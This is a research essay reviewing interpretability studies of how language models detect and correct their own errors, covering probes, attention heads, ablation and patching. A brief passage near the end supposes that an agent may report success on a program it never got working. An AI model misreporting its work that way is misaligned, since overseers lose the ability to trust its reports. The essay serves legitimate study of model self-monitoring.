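Each v is a vector that stays fixed after training, and each m depends on the current hidden state. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time, so the model needs attention heads to compare numbers at two places in the text.

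Researchers test a part of a model by ablating it (setting its output to zero) or by patching in its output from another run. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) points out that patching can show that a set of heads carries enough information to change the model's behaviour, but not that the model needs those heads. Ablation tests whether the model needs them.

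### A check against a stated target

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose a task where they could guess in advance what checking would involve. The task was CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The trained model's reasoning traces were so uniform that a program could find every check.

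In one trace, the model has the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and must reach 28:

| Attempt | Result the model writes | Verdict the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

The analysis suggests that the last check works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes 28 as the result.
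2. Attention heads at that point attend to the 28 in the prompt. When the result is right, 33 of the model's 576 heads give at least a tenth of their attention to the target. Lee and colleagues call them previous-token heads, meaning that they attend to earlier occurrences of the current token.
3. The output of these heads activates particular feed-forward vectors, mostly in the second half of the network.
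4. Those vectors make words such as "success" and "correctly" more likely. The model writes "this works" and stops searching.

To find the vectors, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the model would write "this" or "not". They then picked the 50 feed-forward vectors in each layer most similar to each of the probe's two directions. The vectors on the "not" side were close to words such as "failed" and "incorrect", often in Chinese.

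On 300 problems that the model had originally solved and verified, ablating the 33 heads made it almost always reject its correct solutions and keep searching. The researchers then ranked the heads by how strongly each one's weights would activate the "success" vectors, and ablated them one by one in that order. Ablating three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable the check.

Ablating the "success" vectors alone made "this" less likely, but it usually remained the model's first choice. Ablating the "failure" vectors as well had a larger effect, even though those vectors are inactive when the answer is right. This is because an inactive vector in this model has a slightly negative m instead of zero, and adding a small negative amount of "failure" pushes the hidden state towards "success".

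The heads seem to signal a match rather than an error, and the model rejects an answer when that signal is absent. The model doesn't check the arithmetic this way. The first line of the trace is wrong, since 40 − 14 − 20 is 6, but the verdict is still right because neither 6 nor −10 is 28. If an arithmetic error happened to produce 28, this check would presumably accept the answer.

The control for the ablation could be stricter. Lee and colleagues compared their three heads with three heads sampled at random, whereas *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, because some layers affect the output more than others. Heads sampled from the whole network would mostly come from outside layer 17, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the three selected heads from the effect of disturbing that layer. Other ways of scoring the heads produced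 different small sets that also disabled the check, and Lee and colleagues say they found a critical component, not the full circuit.

The mechanism is less concentrated in other models. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, given worked examples in the prompt, ablating the 33 heads still disrupted nearly every check, but ablating the three had less effect. Training on the game may have strengthened an existing mechanism. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the smaller set contained 351 of 1,920 heads, and ablating it usually only delayed the right verdict. The model would reject a correct solution, then write something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

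All four parts of outcome-monitoring are visible in the small model. The aim is the 28 in the prompt, the result is the 28 that the model has just written, the heads compare them, and the outcome of that comparison determines whether the search continues. But because the target appears in the prompt, a head that attends to an earlier copy of the current token could make the comparison even if nothing in the model represented 28 as a goal. Writing the target as "half of 56", or asking for any number except 28, could test this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that most reasoning tasks don't include the answer to check against in the prompt.

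### Checks that only match digits

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found heads that similarly compare two numbers, neither of which is a target. They had four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge whether solutions to short word problems were valid. Some solutions contained a planted error, either in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") or in the final statement ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples").

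Each test item was a pair, one solution with an error and one without, and a model had to judge both correctly. Average accuracy ranged from about 60% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 99% for a version of that model specialised in mathematics. But when the same wrong number appeared in both the calculation and the final answer ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"), Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only 12% of the pairs right, usually because it accepted the wrong solution. The other models also had great difficulty.

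The model seems to miss errors repeated in both the sum and the final answer because of a group of attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. One of them, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when they match. If both are the same wrong number, such as 16, the head behaves as it does for a correct solution. The researchers took the outputs of six consistency heads from runs with an error only in the sum and patched them into runs with the repeated error. The model then detected many of the repeated errors.

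When asked to complete the equation, all four models gave the right result every time. However, linear probes could read that result only in the higher layers, while the validity check took place in the middle layers. A head in layer 12 can use only the output of layer 11, including for earlier tokens. If the network works out that 5 + 8 is 13 around layer 22, the head cannot use that result, even at later tokens.

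To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state from layer 22 at the "1" of "16" and added it to layer 1 at the "6". At the "1", the higher layers compute which digit should come next, so this hidden state probably contains information about the correct digit, 3. Adding it at the "6" would let the middle layers detect the conflict. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points, with little loss on the errors the model could already detect. The model therefore had both the right sum and a way of comparing numbers, but the two weren't connected.

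The researchers planted these errors, but the repeated kind resembles errors that models make themselves. A model that has wrongly written "467+385=842" will normally use 842 in its next sentence. The two numbers then match, so a check that compares them won't detect the error. The gap may also help explain why writing out a second calculation can be useful. Once the new result is in the text, the model processes it from the first layer up, so the heads in the middle layers can use it.

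The evidence comes from small models and sums of two single digits, and the method for finding the relevant connections is approximate. Still, the evidence shows that a component can look like an error detector, and control the model's verdict, without comparing anything with the truth or a goal. In the apple problem, both of the numbers being compared come from the solution under review, whereas in CountDown one comes from the user's request. A head that matches digits might make either comparison, depending on where it attends, so finding such a head isn't enough to show that a model monitors outcomes.

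### Faulty steps in a map of the computation

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao and colleagues look for signs of an error in the computation as a whole. They replace the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, which represent each block's computation as a small number of active features. For each reasoning step, they build a graph by tracing the strongest influences back from the output to the features and input tokens. The graph's links show how much one feature contributed to another.

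They summarise each graph in numbers such as how many features are active, how strongly they influence the output and how densely they are connected. A classifier then learns to tell the graphs of right steps from those of wrong ones. The table gives its AUROC for detecting wrong steps:

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
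| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The best of the other methods used only the model's output scores. The linear probe used the hidden state averaged over the step and did much worse than the arithmetic probes of Sun and colleagues, which used a single well-chosen token. The comparison therefore doesn't show that graphs contain information a good probe would miss.

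Wrong steps were also rare, which makes the arithmetic score less impressive in practice. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the right ones on arithmetic and about 80% on GSM8K.

The graphs of wrong steps differ from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.55 on arithmetic. If the model had one internal signal for every kind of error, the classifiers should have transferred better. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several patterns of failure, but Zhao and colleagues found no single pattern that works for all three tasks.

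They also used a graph to repair a mistake. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the remaining 7. The graph showed unusually strong activity in a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

This is good evidence that the feature helped cause the mistake, but not that the model detected it, because the feature represents multiplication and would be just as active in a step where multiplying was right. A classifier outside the model flagged the step.

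Not every mistake can be traced to one part of the model. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics and finds no single attention head that carries the wrong sign. The strongest head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the feed-forward layers, and ablating it changed no answers. In the Qwen model tested, ablating all the attention heads in a key layer corrected none of 191 errors.

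Wrong traces may also be detectable from many heads at once. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) reports that the outputs of some heads drift towards a characteristic region during wrong traces, and that the distance from this region separates wrong traces from right ones well. Its experiments use only problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt, which excludes problems the model always fails, but the remaining problems can still differ in difficulty. The drift could be part of the failure itself, like the multiplication feature, and need not come from a component that checks for errors.

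### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

A different kind of comparison comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Many such systems estimate how much reward will follow from their current situation (its value) and learn from the prediction error, or change in that estimate, after each step. Neuroscientists use the same idea to explain why certain dopamine neurons respond more to an unexpected reward than to an expected one.

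Demircan, Saanum and colleagues found features in Llama 3 70B that closely match prediction errors when the model learns simple tasks from rewards given in its prompt. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in models working on ordinary problems, where no reward appears in the text. They define the prediction error of paragraph t as

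δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is the question plus everything the model has written through paragraph t, and V(sₜ) is the continuation value, estimated from rollouts. At the end of the response, V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, but Xu and colleagues set it so close to 1 that it has almost no effect.

Suppose a model has a 0.75 chance of solving a problem before it starts. With γ = 1, a failed attempt might go like this:

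| Paragraph | V before | V after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the right equation | 0.75 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 2. Drops a minus sign | 0.875 | 0.25 | −0.625 |
| 3. Gives a wrong answer | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The three prediction errors add up to −0.75, the difference between the final result and the chance of success at the start. The formula therefore divides this shortfall among the paragraphs and assigns most of it to the one with the mistake.

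Xu and colleagues trained one probe to predict value and another to predict δ. When they removed the inputs with the smallest weights from each probe, the remaining 1% or so predicted about as well as the full set. They call these remaining inputs value neurons and dopamine neurons, respectively. "Neuron" here means one of the numbers in the hidden state, though interpretability researchers usually use the word for a unit inside a feed-forward block. The names are an analogy, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that these numbers work like brain cells.

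Before the model has written anything, the value neurons predict success only moderately well. Across four models and two benchmarks, their AUROC averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. At the end of the response, the neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but each score was calculated across different problems, so differences in difficulty could still account for much of the result.

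The dopamine neurons are more relevant to a particular attempt. In the published examples, the activity of one, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured δ was only 0.28. That figure covers only paragraphs where δ was above 0.3 or below −0.3, which would leave just the second paragraph in the example.

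A search experiment provides better evidence. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and the dopamine probe selected which to keep. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for selection by the model's own estimate that a candidate was right. All four candidates continue the same partial solution, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the probe's choices. The probe could still be relying on the candidates' wording, since the experiment didn't include a classifier trained on the text. Its advantage over random choice was about eight percentage points in two of the models and about two in the third.

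### What happens when the value neurons are zeroed

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model needs its value neurons. In Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, they zeroed the top 1% in layer 2, which is about 36 of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state. The table shows the effect on accuracy, in per cent:

| | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC (science questions) | PopQA (facts) | EntityQuestions (facts) |
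|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 42.6 | 27.2 |
| Value neurons zeroed | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 24.2 |

Accuracy fell sharply on the three reasoning benchmarks, but factual recall hardly changed. Zeroing the same number of random neurons in layer 2 did not lower accuracy on MATH500, and neither did zeroing neurons that a similar probe had picked out for predicting the next token.

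Xu and colleagues suggest that the value neurons may be specifically related to reward, but reasoning could suffer more for other reasons. One is that reasoning responses are longer. If the damage gave every token a 0.2% chance of derailing the response, about 98% of ten-token answers would survive, but only about 45% of 400-token solutions would. Another is that the neurons may contribute to calculation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that ablating certain feed-forward neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves many other abilities largely intact. This selective damage does not show that those neurons estimate the chance of success.

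The results for other layers also suggest wider damage. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 5 reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2%, but a model that had lost only its ability to estimate how well it was doing should still be able to solve easy problems.

Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and name two unresolved problems. A probe trained on different rollouts might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with the coordinates of the hidden state that have unusually large values. This overlap could explain much of the damage, because each layer first rescales its input by the input's overall size, so zeroing a few very large values changes all the others too. Zeroing coordinates chosen by four existing methods for finding unusual or influential parts of a network did less harm in layer 2, lowering MATH500 scores by at most 9.4 points. That makes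 the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The positions of the value neurons are fairly stable. Of the neurons in the top 1% of either the original Qwen-2.5-7B or its reinforcement-trained version, 28% were in the top 1% of both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that information about value exists before reinforcement learning. But coordinates with unusually large values might also stay in the same places, so the overlap doesn't show what the neurons do. Xu and colleagues also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report what it found.

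Even if the dopamine neurons track prediction errors, they would be comparing an attempt with expectations rather than with its aim. In a capability gap, V is near 0 from the start and δ stays near 0 too, even though the attempt misses its aim completely. Value is closer to what outcome-monitoring requires, because it depends on whether the attempt will succeed. But the standard of success here comes from the answer key that the researchers used to train the probe, and the ablations don't show that the model itself represents that standard. A more informative experiment would change the estimate of value without affecting the model's ability to calculate, and test whether the model then checks its work more or gives up sooner.

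## Experiments on whether the model uses the signal

Zeroing the value neurons did too much damage to show whether a model uses them. Two 2026 studies tested more directly whether models use error signals, and they seem to disagree. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's hidden state just after its answer helps determine whether the model will endorse that answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan and colleagues describe a signal that predicts mistakes in reasoning traces. Their four attempts to improve the model's answers with it failed, and they conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

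### Asking the model to check its answer

Kumaran and colleagues start from two psychological accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, the evidence that selects an answer also determines confidence in it, as it would if confidence were based on log-probability. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the kind needed to detect errors. They compare this distinction to the one between recall and recognition. Someone trying to recall the capital of Australia may come up with "Sydney" and then recognise that it is wrong.

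Their test has three stages:

1. The model answers a question in a few words, without reasoning, and rates its confidence on a ten-step scale.
2. In a new prompt, it sees the question and its own answer, and replies Y or N when asked whether the answer is correct.
3. It sees its verdict as well and answers the question again.

The researchers read the hidden state in the second stage, at the newline between the answer and the request for a verdict.

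Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of 7,227 TriviaQA questions correctly. It endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Log-probability barely predicted which wrong answers it would endorse (AUROC 0.53). Verbal confidence reached 0.70, the two combined reached 0.715, and a linear probe on the model's state at the newline reached 0.958.

Every answer in the comparison that gave 0.958 is wrong, so that figure measures how well the probe separates errors the model is about to reject from errors it is about to endorse. This makes it a probe for self-judgement rather than correctness. Over all answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, measured by how much more probable Y was than N, but only 0.46 with correctness. A monitor built on this probe would miss most of the errors that the model endorses.

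The result matters because the model has largely formed its verdict before anyone asks for one. However, it may not have formed the verdict when it first answered, because the researchers read the hidden state while the model was seeing its answer again. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that showing a model its answer produces exactly the same hidden state as writing the answer did. This is true only if all the earlier text is the same too, but in the verification study, the first prompt contained instructions and a list of confidence ratings that the second prompt left out.

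### Restoring and removing the state after the answer

To test whether the newline state affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues used a measure of error detection called d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With the rounded shares of 98% and 68%, d′ is 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6. A model that endorsed right and wrong answers equally often would have a d′ of 0.

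On 1,000 questions, the researchers replaced the input for each answer token with an average from other questions to remove information about what the model had answered. This reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then patched in hidden states from the unmodified run, one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline state at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss.

Restoring the state at the next token or nine tokens after the newline had no effect at any layer. Probes could still predict the verdict from both positions, so the information they picked up there made no difference to the model's behaviour.

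However, when Kumaran and colleagues ablated the newline state by replacing it with an average, d′ changed by no more than about 0.06. Ablating the last answer token in the same way badly disrupted error detection in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with the answer token ablated and 0.31 with both tokens ablated. The newline state can therefore support error detection, but the model doesn't need it when the answer token is intact, probably because the two carry much of the same information.

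The newline state in the patching result might just contain a copy of the answer, which later layers then evaluate. The verbal-confidence study provides some evidence against this. Kumaran and colleagues took the newline state from a question where the model had low confidence and put it into one where it had high confidence, and the model's stated confidence fell. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence controlled for general disruption. An answer that doesn't fit the question might lower confidence but could hardly raise it, so the state seems to contain an evaluation too. However, Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence ratings, and the verdict may not work in quite the same way.

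In a third experiment, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The model abstained less often when they steered its hidden state towards high confidence and more often when they steered it towards low confidence. However, they had derived the steering direction from the difference between questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and questions where it was not. The direction therefore partly represents an inclination to abstain, and adding it would change the abstention rate even if confidence played no role. They also steered the model before it answered, so the experiment concerns the model's forecast of whether it will be right rather than its detection of an error.

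### Which errors the model can correct

In the verification study, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had endorsed. The third prompt contains the verdict in writing, so this result doesn't show that the hidden state drives the revision directly. The second answers were also often longer and included some reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden, so part of the improvement may come from the reasoning.

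Only about a third of the 856 wrong answers that the model changed became right, and the share was similar whether the model had rejected or endorsed the original. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which revisions would succeed. A combination of behavioural measures scored 0.475, no better than chance, and the newline probe scored 0.614. They take this as evidence that the state the probe reads contains information about whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake.

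If so, the information is weak. The probe scored much higher (0.81 to 0.86) when the researchers supplied the wrong answers, but Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly by itself, so a probe that detected only whether the model knew the answer would also do well. The researchers controlled for this knowledge by sampling 20 answers to each question and counting how many were right. But the baseline with this control scored 0.915, so the test must have covered much easier cases than the 856 revisions.

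The verdict signal transfers between tasks in only one direction. Kumaran and colleagues' second task was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only the "neither" cases because the model almost always endorsed its other answers.

| What the probe predicts | Trivia only | Trained on trivia, tested on MNLI | Trained on MNLI, tested on trivia | MNLI only |
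|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a wrong answer | 0.958 | 0.573 | 0.897 | 0.813 |
| Success of a changed answer | 0.621 | 0.547 | 0.477 | 0.862 |

A probe trained on MNLI predicts verdicts on trivia well, but a probe trained on trivia barely predicts verdicts on MNLI. The trivia probe may rely partly on features that accompany doubt only in trivia. Neither probe transfers when the target is whether a revision succeeds, which makes sense if success depends on knowledge of the particular subject.

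Low cosine similarity between two probes' weights is weak evidence that they detect different things. The two verdict probes in the first row of the table have a similarity of only 0.143, yet one of them still works well on the other's task. This weakens the study's argument that error detection isn't a proxy for question difficulty, which Kumaran and colleagues base on a similarity of only 0.007 between the weights of the verdict probe and those of a probe for question-level knowledge.

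The main findings also appeared in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which endorsed about half of its wrong answers. Its probe scored 0.917 for verdicts on wrong answers, compared with 0.646 for behavioural measures. However, averaging out the answer reduced d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, which suggests that this model bases much of its verdict on the question alone.

### Four attempts to improve reasoning

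Yuan and colleagues studied competition mathematics, where the model writes out its solution in steps. They trained a linear probe on 100 problems, using the hidden state at the last token of each solution, and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95. When they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

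In one example, the model has to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly gets 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gives an error score of 0.932.

The results don't support Yuan and colleagues' description of the model as concealing what it knows. The ratings contain some information about correctness, which they predict with an AUROC of 0.67, and their averages are so close to the top of the five-point scale that there is little room for a difference to appear. The probabilities the model gives to each possible rating might contain more of the signal than the rating it writes. A model could also give high ratings simply because they are common in its training data.

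The 0.95 is also the best case. On held-out problems, the probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85. In a separate analysis of 89 problems, the probe for the same 3B model scored only 0.80 on complete solutions. The researchers also capped the length of solutions, and a solution that reaches the cap ends mid-sentence without a final answer. A probe that reads the last token could easily detect this, which might help explain why ten training problems were enough for a score of 0.92.

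To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues had four models solve 50 problems five times each. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. In three of the models, wrong solutions got higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.65 to 0.69. In Qwen2.5-14B the difference was only 0.13. In a distilled reasoning model with 14 usable problems, wrong solutions scored 0.30 standard deviations lower than right ones, a difference well within the range of chance.

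The probe therefore had only limited information about individual attempts when the researchers tried to use it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the main versions of each intervention:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction during writing | 53 before, 47 to 56 after | 60 before, 60 to 64 after |
| Pick the best of 12 solutions with the probe | 62 (random choice 56, majority vote 75) | 70 (random choice 72, majority vote 75) |
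| Have the model revise every solution | 60 before, 57 after | 70 before, 67 after |
| Have it revise only the wrong ones, using the answer key | 60 before, 61 after | 70 before, 71 after |
| Replace hidden states with those from a right solution | 65 before, 35 after | 33 before, 33 after |
| Blend the two sets of states equally | 65 before, 0 after | 33 before, 7 after |

None of these reliably helped. But picking among 12 solutions tests only the probe, because the model never has a chance to respond to the signal. The probe chose poorly, as its weak within-problem scores would predict. Orgad and colleagues had more success choosing among trivia answers, using a probe on the exact answer token.

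The revision test also provides little evidence about whether the model uses its signal. Even when the researchers asked for a revision only where the solution was wrong, as a perfect detector would allow, accuracy rose by just one point because the model usually couldn't repair the solution.

### Whether these interventions could find a causal role

Subtracting the error direction is closer to a causal test. The researchers changed each hidden state h by the formula

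h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and h·ŵ measures how far the state lies in the error direction. If h·ŵ is 3, then α = 1 reduces it to 0, and α = 8 pushes it to −21. If this direction causes mistakes, removing it should raise accuracy. But if the model uses it to catch mistakes, removing it should leave more of them uncorrected. A failure to raise accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the signal.

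Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy, although steering an alarm signal should also change how often the model rechecks its work and how confident it says it is. The changes in accuracy are also small. With 200 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 3.5 points, so a gain of four points or a loss of six could easily be noise.

They regard patching as their strongest causal test, but it was very crude. A hidden state from the middle of a solution contains the numbers in use, the current operation and the position in the sentence, as well as any error signal, so transplanting it into another solution changes all of these at once. Accuracy was 0% after an equal blend, which shows that the mixture broke the model's text, whatever the role of the error signal. Kumaran and colleagues avoided most of this problem by restoring a state from an undamaged run of the same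 prompt.

One result in the patching experiment even points the other way. Subtracting only the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which Yuan and colleagues don't discuss. However, all the accuracies for this model are consistent with a test of 15 cases, which would make the gain an increase from five correct answers to seven. A test that small can't establish whether the direction matters.

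The two studies are compatible because a signal can drive a verdict when someone asks for one and still do nothing to repair reasoning under way. Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's verdict by changing a hidden state, while Yuan and colleagues changed hidden states and saw no improvement in solutions. A verdict only requires enough information to choose between Y and N, but a repair requires the right answer or a better method. Gemma showed the same gap within a single experiment, where it changed nearly all the wrong answers it rejected but got only about a third of its revisions right.

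Neither study tests whether an error signal makes a model stop and check its work during reasoning, though Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the signal this way. Researchers could test this by raising the signal after a correct step to see whether the model rechecks it, and lowering the signal after an incorrect step to see whether the model continues without checking.

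### The model's own errors and other people's

Models accept their own mistakes more readily than mistakes from other sources. On 1,929 trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers. It endorsed only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, 11% of answers that were clearly wrong but on the right topic, and 2% of unrelated ones. The prompt called the answers Gemma hadn't produced "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer", but this label may not explain the difference. Gemma's own errors are the answers it assigned the highest probability, so it is likely to judge them more plausible than other wrong answers.

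Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, removes this problem by using the same error in both conditions. After a question such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", the statement "The answer is 3." appears either as part of the user's message or as the beginning of the model's own reply. Tsui measures the difference with

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

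One version of Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 36.3% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 55.6% when it was in the user's. This relative drop of 34.7% is its blind spot. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui also tested steering, by averaging the difference between hidden states in the two conditions and using it to move the state at the end of the error towards the user's-turn condition. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this generally increased the number of corrections, including on datasets not used to find the direction. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

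Neither the word nor the direction contains information about what the mistake is, so the models must already have been able to get the right answer when they made the error. But they might have then solved the problem again from scratch, without using an error signal, and Tsui didn't probe for one. The position of the error also differs between the conditions. After "The answer is 3." in its own turn, a model would normally stop, whereas an error in the user's message is followed by a new reply.

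The blind spot is much smaller for natural mistakes. When Tsui moved models' own uncorrected errors to the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may be unable to detect the rest wherever they appear. Like other results from planted mistakes, the 64.5% figure is better evidence of what a model can do with an error it is able to recognise than of how often it recognises its own.

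### Doubt in the middle of a solution

An agent that monitors its own work has to notice problems before anyone asks. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested whether models do this in their written output. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems and, after every step, rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in each solution.

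At that step, average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by at least ten points in 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in no more than 1.6% for the other models. When Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution, the ratings separated sound steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56. Theron didn't examine hidden states, so these models may have had an error signal that their ratings didn't reflect.

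Theron then stopped solutions right after the first wrong step, replaced the model's ratings with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. Low ratings led to more corrections in all four models. For Llama, the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose from 10.6% to 20.8%. But the models also acted on low ratings that were unjustified. After a sound step, these ratings reduced Llama's success rate from 81.8% to 68.8%.

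If a model had an error signal and used it, injected doubt should trigger more rechecking after a wrong step than after a right one. Theron's data allow a rough comparison. The table shows how often models began to recheck after a rating of 10%, when their instructions also told them to re-examine earlier steps if the rating fell below 50%:

| Model | After a wrong step | After a right step |
|---|---|---|
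| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The recheck rates are almost the same, so the decision to recheck seems to depend on the written rating and hardly at all on whether there is an error. The instruction may hide a weaker effect of the error, because a model that follows it would recheck whether or not there is an error. Theron also counted rechecks by searching for words such as "wait" and "mistake", which doesn't measure how carefully the model checked.

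Since unjustified doubt does harm, anyone who uses a detector to trigger rechecking needs it to be right often enough. Theron gives the minimum share of flags that must be correct:

minimum precision = loss on sound steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on sound steps)

For Llama without the extra instruction, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. For the other models it ranges from 36% to 67%.

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, used a signal from hidden states as the trigger. They interrupted a model during a maths solution and had it write a question about its latest step. A second copy of the model answered the question, and the first copy then rewrote the step. A small neural network used the hidden states before and after the question to predict how likely the model was to reach the right answer. It made this prediction before the second copy replied, so the prediction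 was based only on the solution and the question. The predictions correlated only modestly with the actual success rate (0.2 to 0.36).

Luo and colleagues intervened when the predicted chance of success was low. Their more selective version, which also used a separate model to pick out weak steps, intervened in 539 cases, including 277 where the model's usual answer was wrong and 262 where it was right. The benefits and harms nearly cancelled out, leaving an average gain of 0.22 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 13.8 points in cases where the model had been right in all five of its ordinary attempts. It rose by 19.3 points where the model had given the same wrong answer all five times, but there were only 28 such cases.

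Luo and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't necessarily use the information in its hidden state to assess its own solution. Their experiment shows that acting on this predictor from outside the model brings little benefit, but it provides less evidence about the effect of the questions themselves. Some of the gains and losses would appear if the model simply tried again, since a group of five right answers, for example, can only stay the same or get worse.

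## Error signals in agents at work on long tasks

Unlike a model answering a question, an agent has to keep working with the results of its mistakes. A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads files, edits one, runs some tests, reads the output and edits again, often for fifty steps or more. A bad edit stays in the project and affects everything that follows. Tools report some of the failures, so the agent's context accumulates evidence about how the work is going. The whole job is judged only at the end, often by tests that the agent never sees.

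A researcher can train a probe to predict whether the program is broken now, whether the run will end in failure, or whether the agent's final report will be true. The answer to one of these questions often doesn't determine the answers to the others. A program that fails its tests at step 10 may pass them at step 40, and an agent that never gets the program working may still report success.

### Whether the program works now

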